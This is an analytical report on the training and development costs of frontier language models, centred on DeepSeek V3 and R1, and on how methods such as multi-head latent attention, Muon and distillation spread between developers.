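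- The count is an outside estimate, and Amodei, who repeats it, adds that "we can't be certain it is true". Patel and colleagues express the most confidence in a much lower figure, saying that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have invested more than $500 million in chips.
- The $944 million probably covers several years. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for 50,000 chips comes to only about $60 million a year.

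Amodei uses the 50,000 chips to argue that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US laboratories. That seems too strong, at least for OpenAI. Spreading the $1.6 billion over four years gives $400 million a year. Adding the $944 million in operating costs brings the annual total to about $640 million if they cover four years, or $1.3 billion if they cover only one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, including $1.8 billion to run its models for users. Even with High-Flyer's share included, DeepSeek's computing budget was between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's. That gap is far smaller than the thousandfold one people get by comparing $5.576 million with OpenAI's annual budget.

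### What R1 added to the bill

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it didn't publish the training cost. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate and that the figure would reveal more chips than DeepSeek wanted to admit having. Epoch AI used the length of R1's answers and the number of training steps to estimate that R1 added about $1 million to the cost of V3, but warned that it had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each step.

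DeepSeek released the real figure in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. An updated version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks this down:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
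| R1-Zero, an experimental model trained only by reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU-hours match the description of the runs. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, or about 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours. If these figures are right, DeepSeek didn't need a secret stock of chips to train R1.

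Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 spent on R1 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. Quoting $294,000 as the cost of R1 is the same kind of mistake as comparing V3's final run with a company's budget. Together, the final runs cost about $5.87 million. Even that leaves out preparatory experiments that DeepSeek mentions but doesn't price, in which it tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips.

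R1 was also cheap because of when DeepSeek built it. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and developers were only beginning to spend money on this kind of reinforcement learning. Amodei argued that at that stage, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brings huge gains, so several companies could make good reasoning models at about the same time. He expected this to end as the leading companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. A company trying to match a current reasoning model therefore can't base its post-training budget on R1's.

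### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Amodei made a different argument that accepts the $5.576 million as correct. He estimated that costs fall fourfold each year, so a later model should have been cheaper anyway. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, not billions, and he concluded that V3 came close to the performance of US models 7 to 10 months older "for a good deal less cost".

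Amodei expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost 3 to 4 times less by the time V3 came out. V3 was not as good, and he estimated the gap at a factor of 2 in compute. He therefore considered a cost about 8 times lower (2 × 4) "totally normal", and called V3 "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The first step is somewhat too large. A fourfold fall takes a full year, but by Amodei's own dates, Anthropic trained Sonnet only 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3. In that time the cost should fall by a factor of

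4^(7/12) ≈ 2.2 to 4^(10/12) ≈ 3.2

Including the factor of 2 for lower quality, an on-trend V3 would have cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less than Sonnet, not 8 times. V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost between about $25 million and $35 million, and ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost $50 million. Amodei declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is true.

The calculation can also be run backwards, to find the yearly fall in cost that the two models imply:

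| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yearly fall if V3 was worse by a factor of 2 | Yearly fall if V3 was equally good |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2.0–2.7× | 4.6–8.9× |
| $30 million | 3.3–5.5× | 7.5–18× |
| $50 million | 6.1–13× | 14–43× |

The quality of V3 matters as much as the cost of Sonnet. *DeepSeek-R1* reports mixed results from DeepSeek's own tests. V3 did much better than the October 2024 version of Sonnet on competition mathematics, solving 39% of the problems in one contest against 16%. It did worse on graduate-level science questions (59% against 65%) and on repairing real software (42% against 51%). This supports Amodei's statement that Sonnet was still clearly better at practical coding, but summarising the difference between the models as a single factor of 2 requires a judgement about which abilities matter.

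Amodei also compared V3's saving with the tenfold fall in price between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but prices are weak evidence about training costs.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei wrote the essay to defend US restrictions on selling chips to China. Arguing that DeepSeek had done nothing unusual and had needed many chips served both interests. But Amodei also praised DeepSeek's engineering and said that V3 deserved more attention than R1. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by a different method, estimating that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US laboratories in software efficiency. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls fourfold each year, a model that needs twice as much compute as the leading models is also six months behind.

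V3 is therefore consistent with a wide range of trends, including the 10× to 20× a year that best fits catch-up progress, and it isn't evidence that costs suddenly began to fall faster. Amodei predicted in an interview with ChinaTalk that several developers would soon produce models as good as V3 very cheaply.

### Costs reported for later models

Developers and journalists still quote final-run costs. In November 2025, reports put the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

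Yang objected to what the reported sum leaves out, but the sum is plausible for a final run. The underlying K2 model has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At V3's rate of 1.23 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, that would take 2.4 million GPU-hours, or $4.8 million at $2 an hour.

The same method gives a rough cost for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's, so at V3's rate it would need about 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million. At chip prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it would cost $12 million to $24 million. These are estimates rather than figures DeepSeek disclosed, and V4's more elaborate post-training would add to them.

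### How much goes on experiments

The final training run can be a small part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of that paid for the final runs of the models OpenAI released over roughly the following year, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo. The rest went on experiments, creating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

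The estimate relies on figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. OpenAI recorded $1 billion a year for research computing and spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, and so put the cost at $2 billion.

Two Chinese developers published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu used those figures to make the same comparison for followers. The last column below is calculated from Denain and Wu's percentages.

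| Developer | R&D computing in a year | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D computing per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the Chinese developers' final runs from the compute each model needed, using wide ranges for chip prices and utilisation. About 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, final runs' share of its spending falls to about 12%, close to Zhipu's. That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the video research from MiniMax's other spending. These are shares of spending, and chips stand idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a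 larger share of the computation performed.

These ratios give a rough idea of what DeepSeek spent on computing to develop V3 and R1. If the $5.87 million for the final runs was between 10% and 23% of its research computing, the total was about $25 million to $60 million. The chip count gives a ceiling of about $350 million, which is the value, at $2 an hour, of keeping 20,000 H800s and H100s busy with research for a whole year. Anywhere in this wide range, the computing for development cost several times as much as the final runs and far less than $1.6 billion.

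The figure also leaves out staff costs. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 and say that it allegedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million a year. If average pay was a quarter of that, the annual total was nearly $50 million, almost nine times the cost of V3's final training run.

Like should therefore be compared with like:

| Quantity | DeepSeek | Suitable comparison |
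|---|---|---|
| One final run | $5.6 million for V3 | About $62 million for Llama 3.1 405B, "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| R&D computing in a year | Roughly $25 million to $350 million | $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, $216 million at Zhipu, $141 million at MiniMax |
| All computing in a year | Roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion, including High-Flyer's | About $6.8 billion at OpenAI in 2024 |

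### Which costs a follower avoids

Denain and Wu list several ways for a follower to skip some of the leader's experiments: reading publications and hearing rumours, studying how a leader's model behaves, training on its outputs, or simply knowing that a result is possible. R1 is an example of the last. Once OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek no longer had to wonder whether the approach was worth pursuing, though it still had to find a recipe that worked. (Whether DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs is a separate dispute.)

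If followers skip most of the exploration, they should spend a larger share of their computing budgets on final runs than a leader does. Denain and Wu consider the evidence for this inconclusive, because it covers only three companies and the errors are large. For every dollar spent on final runs, MiniMax spent about 64% less than OpenAI on other research computing, but Zhipu spent only about 24% less. Zhipu's true saving may be smaller, because its figure covers only computing services bought from other companies and omits its own hardware.

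The absolute amounts differ much more. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research computing outside its final runs, about 24 times as much as Zhipu ($190 million) and 41 times as much as MiniMax ($110 million). Not all of the gap comes from savings through copying, because the two followers' final runs are also much smaller and their models are less capable.

However much a follower knows, it still has to pay for the final run, for chips or their rental, and for engineers who can make a published method work on its own cluster. DeepSeek, for instance, could not have copied its communication schedule from a company with faster connections between chips. A follower also has to repeat some experiments at a smaller scale, as DeepSeek did with its 30-billion-parameter model, because a method that suits one design can fail in another.

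How much a follower saves depends on how much the leader has explored and how much of that becomes known. Leaders are quickly doing more exploration. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

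## How methods spread between developers, and how much stays inside firms

A follower can skip one of the leader's experiments only if it learns the result. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to try to measure how much developers have in common and how much each keeps to itself.

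### Shared progress and company progress

The regression explains each model's score on MMLU-Pro, the broad multiple-choice test, after a correction for random guessing:

logit(score) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(compute) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

- β_c measures the gain from scale.
- δ_t is the average gain for all models released in period t, which Mertens and colleagues treat as shared progress.
- ν_j is the advantage of developer j over small developers, or its "secret sauce". It could come from better data, engineering or fine-tuning, or from larger models that the developer uses as teachers.
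- ε_i is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

Each of the last three effects is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(effect/β_c), the increase that would raise the score by the same amount. Shared progress from the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) to the last (July 2024 to March 2025) was 0.692 and β_c was 0.789, so the gain was equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute.

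Differences between developers were larger. Small developers needed 61 times as much compute as the most efficient developers to reach the same score. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. Even after allowing for release dates, a model at the 10th percentile needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to do as well.

Across all 809 models, scale explains 32% of the variation in scores, and model-specific effects explain 47%. Company effects account for most of the rest. Shared progress explains very little, but it could still be fast, because a method that everyone uses doesn't create differences between models.

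Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model of the first period with the best of the last, and the first model to score 15% with the smallest that later did so. The contributions are in log-odds:

| Contribution | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30%) to GPT-4.5 (85%) | Smallest model at 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
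| Company effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effects | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance. The compute needed to reach the fixed score fell 50-fold, and company effects contributed slightly more to that fall than shared progress did. The company contribution is the difference between Nvidia and Google, so a follower without Nvidia's techniques would get only the gains from shared progress.

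The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so shared progress was roughly 3.4× a year. A follower with only this shared progress, a flat budget and a tenth of the leader's compute would need 22 months to catch up. That is about twice as long as it would take at 10× to 20× a year, the range that best fits catch-up progress as a whole. Followers must therefore also be gaining from their own methods and data, or from other people's models.

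The 3.4× is a loose average, because the whole gain had appeared by the middle period (0.702, against 0.692 in the last). Among the 122 models from major developers, shared progress was only about 2.2× and not statistically distinguishable from zero progress. Much of the "shared" gain may therefore be ordinary diffusion, with smaller developers adopting what larger ones already knew.

### Why DeepSeek looks inefficient

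The company estimates contain a surprise. They are factors relative to small developers, calculated from the regression's coefficients:

| Developer | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× |
| Microsoft | 60.5× |
| 01.AI | 23× |
| xAI | 13× |
| OpenAI | 10× |
| Anthropic | 9× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× |
| Google | 6× |
| Meta | 5× |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× |

DeepSeek surprisingly comes last in the estimates, behind Meta, even though V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute. This is partly because the estimates are very uncertain. The standard errors give a range of 0.6× to 8× for DeepSeek and 0.2× to about 550× for OpenAI.

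Mertens and colleagues also seem to have miscounted compute. They list DeepSeek-V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ operations, which is the result of counting all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. The true figure is about 10²⁴·⁵, or 18 times less. Counting total parameters makes every mixture-of-experts model look wasteful, and DeepSeek is the developer best known for these models.

The figures for the top two developers probably err in the other direction. Minitron 4B is a cut-down version of a 15-billion-parameter Nvidia model, which also served as its teacher. Its listed compute, 10²¹·⁴ operations, covers only about 100 billion tokens of training and excludes the compute used to train the parent model. Microsoft's small Phi models were trained heavily on text written by larger models. Both companies had a real advantage, but it depended on first having a larger model.

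The same errors affect the findings about the frontier. The paper's compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for closed models. Epoch AI has estimated how many chips OpenAI used and for how long. If OpenAI got the same speed from each chip as Meta and DeepSeek did, training would have taken only 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, at most about an eighth of the paper's figure. With the paper's own β_c, compute would then explain between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, so scale would still be the main factor.

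The finding doesn't hold up as well for open-weight models. As a check, Mertens and colleagues left out the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period, and concluded that scale was still the main driver. But V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which at the paper's β_c explains about a quarter of the improvement in its score. Most of the rest would be better methods and data. The quarter is a rough figure because a proper correction would recalculate the whole regression, including β_c.

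The analysis also has more general limits. Of the 809 models, 770 derive from just 211 base models, so the sample represents far fewer than 809 separate training runs. The analysis leaves out reasoning models such as o1 and ends in March 2025. It relies mainly on one test, and when it was repeated with hard mathematics problems, the shared gain rose to 11× and the spread within developers to 186×. Large differences between companies probably do exist, but the analysis can't reliably rank the companies.

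### Designs that spread through papers and weights

A regression can't show how a method spread from one firm to another. When the method is part of a model's design, its spread is often easy to trace, because anyone can inspect the weights of an open-weight model.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about earlier text, in May 2024. By February 2025 other researchers had published two papers on adding it to existing models, both of which appear in the references of *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025). In July 2025, Moonshot AI used it in Kimi K2. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), says openly that the design is similar to DeepSeek-V3's and compares the two:

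| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |

Moonshot ran its own experiments before changing DeepSeek's V3 design. With the number of active parameters held fixed, adding experts kept lowering the loss. Going from 32 experts per active one, as in V3, to 48 reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.15. Moonshot also tested the number of attention heads, the parallel units that process information from earlier text. Doubling them improved the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but would have raised the arithmetic for each new token by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. Moonshot therefore used half as many heads as V3. DeepSeek's published design gave Moonshot a good starting point, so it could use its experiments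 to look for improvements.

Mistral AI, a French developer, followed in December 2025. Its page *Mistral Large 3* (2025) describes the model only as having a "granular Mixture-of-Experts architecture", and the company published no technical report. Because the weights were open, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka could examine them, and he found V3's design with a single difference.

*Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka's catalogue of model entries, listed multi-head latent attention in 36 of 138 entries by late November 2026. Thirty of those 36 came from about a dozen developers other than DeepSeek. Some are successive versions of the same model, so the count overstates the number of separate decisions to adopt the method. Another 96 entries use grouped-query attention, an older way to save memory in which several heads share the same stored data. Meta still uses it in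 Muse Spark Open, from October 2026. Many developers decide they don't need a newer method even when it has been published and anyone can use it.

A later DeepSeek method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, spread faster. A small component picks out the earlier tokens that matter most (typically up to 2,048), so the model doesn't have to consult all of them. DeepSeek released it in September 2025. Zhipu AI adopted it in GLM-5, released on 12 February 2026 according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). Models from Tencent, Mistral, Moonshot and Baidu followed between August and November. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by converting 24 layers of Kimi K3 to sparse attention after pre-training, so it didn't have to wait for its next large training run.

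Developers borrow methods from one another. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, combines three DeepSeek methods with Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot introduced in October 2025. Moonshot's method refined one that Alibaba had used the month before.

All of these exchanges are between open-weight developers, so they show that followers learn from each other. Premise 2 is that followers learn from the leaders. *DeepSeek-V4* provides a small example of this by citing OpenAI and an earlier paper for "attention sinks", a trick that lets an attention head give almost no weight to any earlier token. Leaders may borrow from DeepSeek too, but outsiders cannot check.

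### Muon, from a hobby contest to a trillion parameters

Muon, the optimiser from the nanoGPT speedrun, began even further from the large laboratories. Keller Jordan and others introduced it in October 2024, according to Wendling's *Muon Optimizer*.

Adam, the standard optimiser, treats a model's parameters as one long list of separate numbers. But most parameters belong to matrices, grids of numbers that stretch their input more in some directions than in others. A few directions usually dominate a proposed change to a matrix. The optimiser Muon adjusts the change so that all directions count about equally, which allows larger steps.

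Doing this exactly is slow on the chips that developers use, so Muon approximates it by repeated multiplication. If *s* is the strength of one direction, the version in *DeepSeek-V4* starts with eight rounds of

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A weak direction with s = 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and to 0.99 after two. A third round overshoots and lowers it to 0.71. DeepSeek therefore adds two rounds with gentler coefficients (2, −1.5 and 0.5), which raise it to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

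An optimiser that works for the speedrun's 124 million parameters may fail with a trillion. Moonshot first tried Muon in Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, in early 2025. *MuonAll* (2025) describes the two changes Muon needed for this, which were shrinking all the parameters slightly at every step and adjusting the size of each update to suit the matrix.

Moonshot found two borrowed methods hard to combine when it developed Kimi K2, which is about 65 times larger. In a test run with 53 billion parameters, some attention scores, which decide how much one token influences another, grew beyond 1,000 and risked ruining the training. A usual remedy is to normalise the quantities behind these scores, but Moonshot couldn't do this with multi-head latent attention, which never builds some of those quantities in full when the model is in use.

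Moonshot solved this by checking the largest score in each attention head after every step and reducing any that exceeded a limit. If the largest score was 400 and the limit was 100, for example, Moonshot multiplied the two sets of weights that produce the score by 0.5 each, which brought the score back to 400 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100. According to *Kimi K2*, the full run had no sudden jumps in loss.

Muon went from a hobby project to a model with a trillion parameters in about nine months. DeepSeek adopted it for V4 in April 2026, citing both Jordan and Moonshot. DeepSeek didn't need Moonshot's fix because V4's new attention design allows the usual remedy.

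Outsiders have kept improving the method. Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) reports that a group of mathematicians worked out the best coefficients for each round, and that record-setting speedruns now use them. Noah Amsel, a member of the group, says Microsoft Research also uses their method.

### Reasoning models, from o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 but didn't publish its training method. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a detailed account of its training. This is probably the best example of a follower replicating a leader's advance without a paper to work from.

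R1's training relies on problems with answers that software can check. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the software gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average) / standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to reason.

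It's not clear how much of this DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also cites public hints such as an OpenAI paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. It adds that every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models think longer by mid-2024. Knowing that the approach worked may have helped DeepSeek more than any of these details.

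The first R1 had the method but was still 12 points behind o1-preview on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran. The updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview was released.

DeepSeek's account let others use its method for much less money. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had spent about $30 using the same kind of training to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to solve number puzzles. Larger reproductions were harder. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 30 on a mathematics contest where DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same base model. They suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper, and had to make several changes of their own to raise the score to 50. They published their code and data in March 2025.

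### How long the traced methods took

| Method | First appearance | Use in another developer's large model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| DeepSeek-V3's design as a whole | December 2024 | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 11 months |
| Kimi Delta Attention | October 2025 | GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | 10 months |
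| Muon | Speedrun, October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | under 5 months |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The only method without a published description had the shortest delay. Learning about a method often doesn't seem to cause the delay. A developer can usually change a model's basic design only when it trains a new model, which may be many months away. But DeepSeek could add reasoning to V3 with a small amount of further training.

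The table can't show a typical delay, because it includes only methods that spread. An important OpenAI or Anthropic technique that nobody has copied would not appear in it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 9 to 12 months to catch up if algorithmic efficiency improves 10× to 20× a year. Adding the table's delays to that would count some of the followers' learning time twice, because the rate comes from models they have already released.

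### People who change employers

Some knowledge is hard to put in a paper, such as how to rescue a failing training run or which promising ideas didn't work. People take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cites earlier research on information technology, where the skills needed to use an innovation were mostly in workers' heads. It proposes that firms similarly benefit from each other's AI investment when they hire each other's staff.

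There is good data on workers' moves between firms. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to reconstruct these moves from 2010 to 2022. They classified a job as AI-related if its title or description contained certain keywords.

The share of AI hires made by the top tenth of hiring firms rose from 56% in 2010 to 73% in 2022. Firms that had already hired many AI staff also attracted slightly more than their proportional share of new AI staff, which wasn't true of other staff. Both findings suggest that job moves help leaders more than followers.

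But in the US, only 73% of the firms at the centre of the AI network were still there a year later, compared with 91% in the network for other jobs. Firms outside the centre were about three times as likely to enter it in the AI network as in the other one. Li and colleagues found that firms became more valuable after they moved towards the centre, by about 2.3% for a typical move (one standard deviation), after allowing for the size of their AI workforce. Better access to other firms' knowledge could explain this, but so could investors' enthusiasm for firms that AI staff want to join.

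None of this shows that a particular person took a particular training method to a new firm. The data end before most of the current competition began. They also include only moves between firms based in the same market (the US, Europe or Southeast Asia), so they can't show whether Chinese open-weight developers learned anything by hiring from leading American developers.

Evidence about individual methods is anecdotal, and in the two clearest cases a leading developer benefited. Jordan now works at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation, so OpenAI has Muon's inventor as well as the public code. OpenAI also hired Brown, which pointed to its interest in reasoning, from Meta, a company that published open-weight models.

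Employees can easily move to a competitor in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, because the state's courts won't enforce most agreements that forbid it. Trade-secret law still forbids employees to take code or confidential documents with them, but it is much harder to stop them from using what they remember, such as which experiments failed.

### What firms keep back

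Leading developers have become more secretive since GPT-2, which makes their models harder to study. Mertens and colleagues could find no official training token counts for many large closed models, and had to use LifeArchitect.ai's estimates for 16 of them. They could usually look up the counts for open-weight models.

Open-weight developers have also become more selective about what they publish. Mistral released Large 3 without a technical report. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* notes that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 without disclosing the number of active parameters, the training data or the training methods. Moonshot promised a report and later gave the active parameter count, and it had already published the two main design changes. These examples don't establish a trend, but they fit a pattern in which developers publish designs, which the weights would reveal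 anyway, and keep more of their data and training recipes private.

The delay between training a model and releasing it also helps keep new methods secret. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-4 in full 218 days after it finished training, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. During that time, the developer can use the model for research, but followers can't study its behaviour.

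This advantage could grow as AI systems do more of the research. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to search for better optimisers in a version of the speedrun that fixes the model and the data. Anthropic's Opus kept stopping and had to be restarted, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but sometimes spent hours making small changes to the same settings. The agents' findings are public, so anyone can copy them. A leader could run the same kind of search in private, with unreleased models and a far larger budget for experiments, without outsiders learning the results.

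We lack good public evidence of how much leaders gain this way, but Gan's formula for the steady gap, (ν − a)/δ, shows why it could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leader makes one month of progress each month (ν = 1), a follower's own research gives it 0.6 months (a = 0.6), and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month (δ = 0.1). The gap then settles at 4 months of progress. If greater secrecy halves δ, the gap doubles to 8 months. If automated research also raises the leader's pace to 1.4, the gap doubles again to 16 months.

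Followers have agents too, including released closed models they can pay to use. If these raise the followers' own pace by the same 0.4, the gap returns to 8 months. Whether automated research helps leaders or followers more therefore depends partly on how much better the leaders' unreleased models are at research than the models everyone can use, and on how much computing power each side has to run the experiments its agents propose.

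## Distillation as a rival explanation of catch-up

Followers can use a leader's released models for distillation as well as for help with research. Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so followers could catch up quickly even if algorithmic methods didn't spread.

### How capability passes from one model to another

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the original form of distillation, the developer trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, the student's loss is

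loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × ln p_student(token)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 6% after the words "The capital of Australia is". The student learns from both figures, and from all the smaller ones, in a single example.

A developer that has only the teacher's text can train the student only on the token that the teacher wrote. If that token was "Canberra", the loss is −ln p_student(Canberra). Over many samples of the teacher's text, this loss averages to the sum above, so the student can learn the same thing from text, but it needs more examples.

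Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling closed models don't reveal enough for outsiders to train a model to match their models' output probabilities. Followers have to train on the text those models produce, so what people now call distillation is mostly training on synthetic data. Some companies also hide their models' reasoning, which leaves followers less to learn from. Lambert thinks Google probably began hiding Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

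A teacher model's worked solution to a mathematics problem gives the student model an example of good reasoning, but doesn't reveal the network design, training data or reward software that produced the teacher. The two models can even have quite different designs. DeepSeek distilled R1, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, into much smaller Qwen and Llama models that aren't mixtures of experts.

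Followers can also use a closed model to grade their own model's answers or to write practice tasks for it. According to Lambert, most distillation is less dramatic work, such as cleaning up and refining existing data.

### R1's outputs against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning by training two copies of the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems, and the other on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1*, and the last column is calculated from them.

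| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself | Share of the gap to R1 that distillation closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |

Distillation won on every test and was also cheap. Epoch AI puts the amount of text needed to distil R1 at about 4 billion tokens. By the six-fold rule, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes

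6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Pre-training V3, the model underneath R1, took about 4,000 times as much.

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua later improved on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and got 50% on the mathematics contest from the same base model, but that is still far below the 72.6% achieved by distillation. A developer with a small model and access to a strong teacher is clearly better off training on the teacher's outputs.

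The result is much less informative about how to build the teacher. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental model, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same contest through reinforcement learning alone, without any example answers. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Distillation also transfers some abilities better than others. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the mathematics contest, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 33.8% on graduate-level science, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. A follower that distils into a small model may therefore seem to have caught up on one test while remaining far behind on another.

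### The accusations and the replies

The best-known early dispute was over R1. When DeepSeek released it in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of taking reasoning that OpenAI's products hide from users. DeepSeek's paper, however, states that the company pre-trained V3, the base model, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pre-training.

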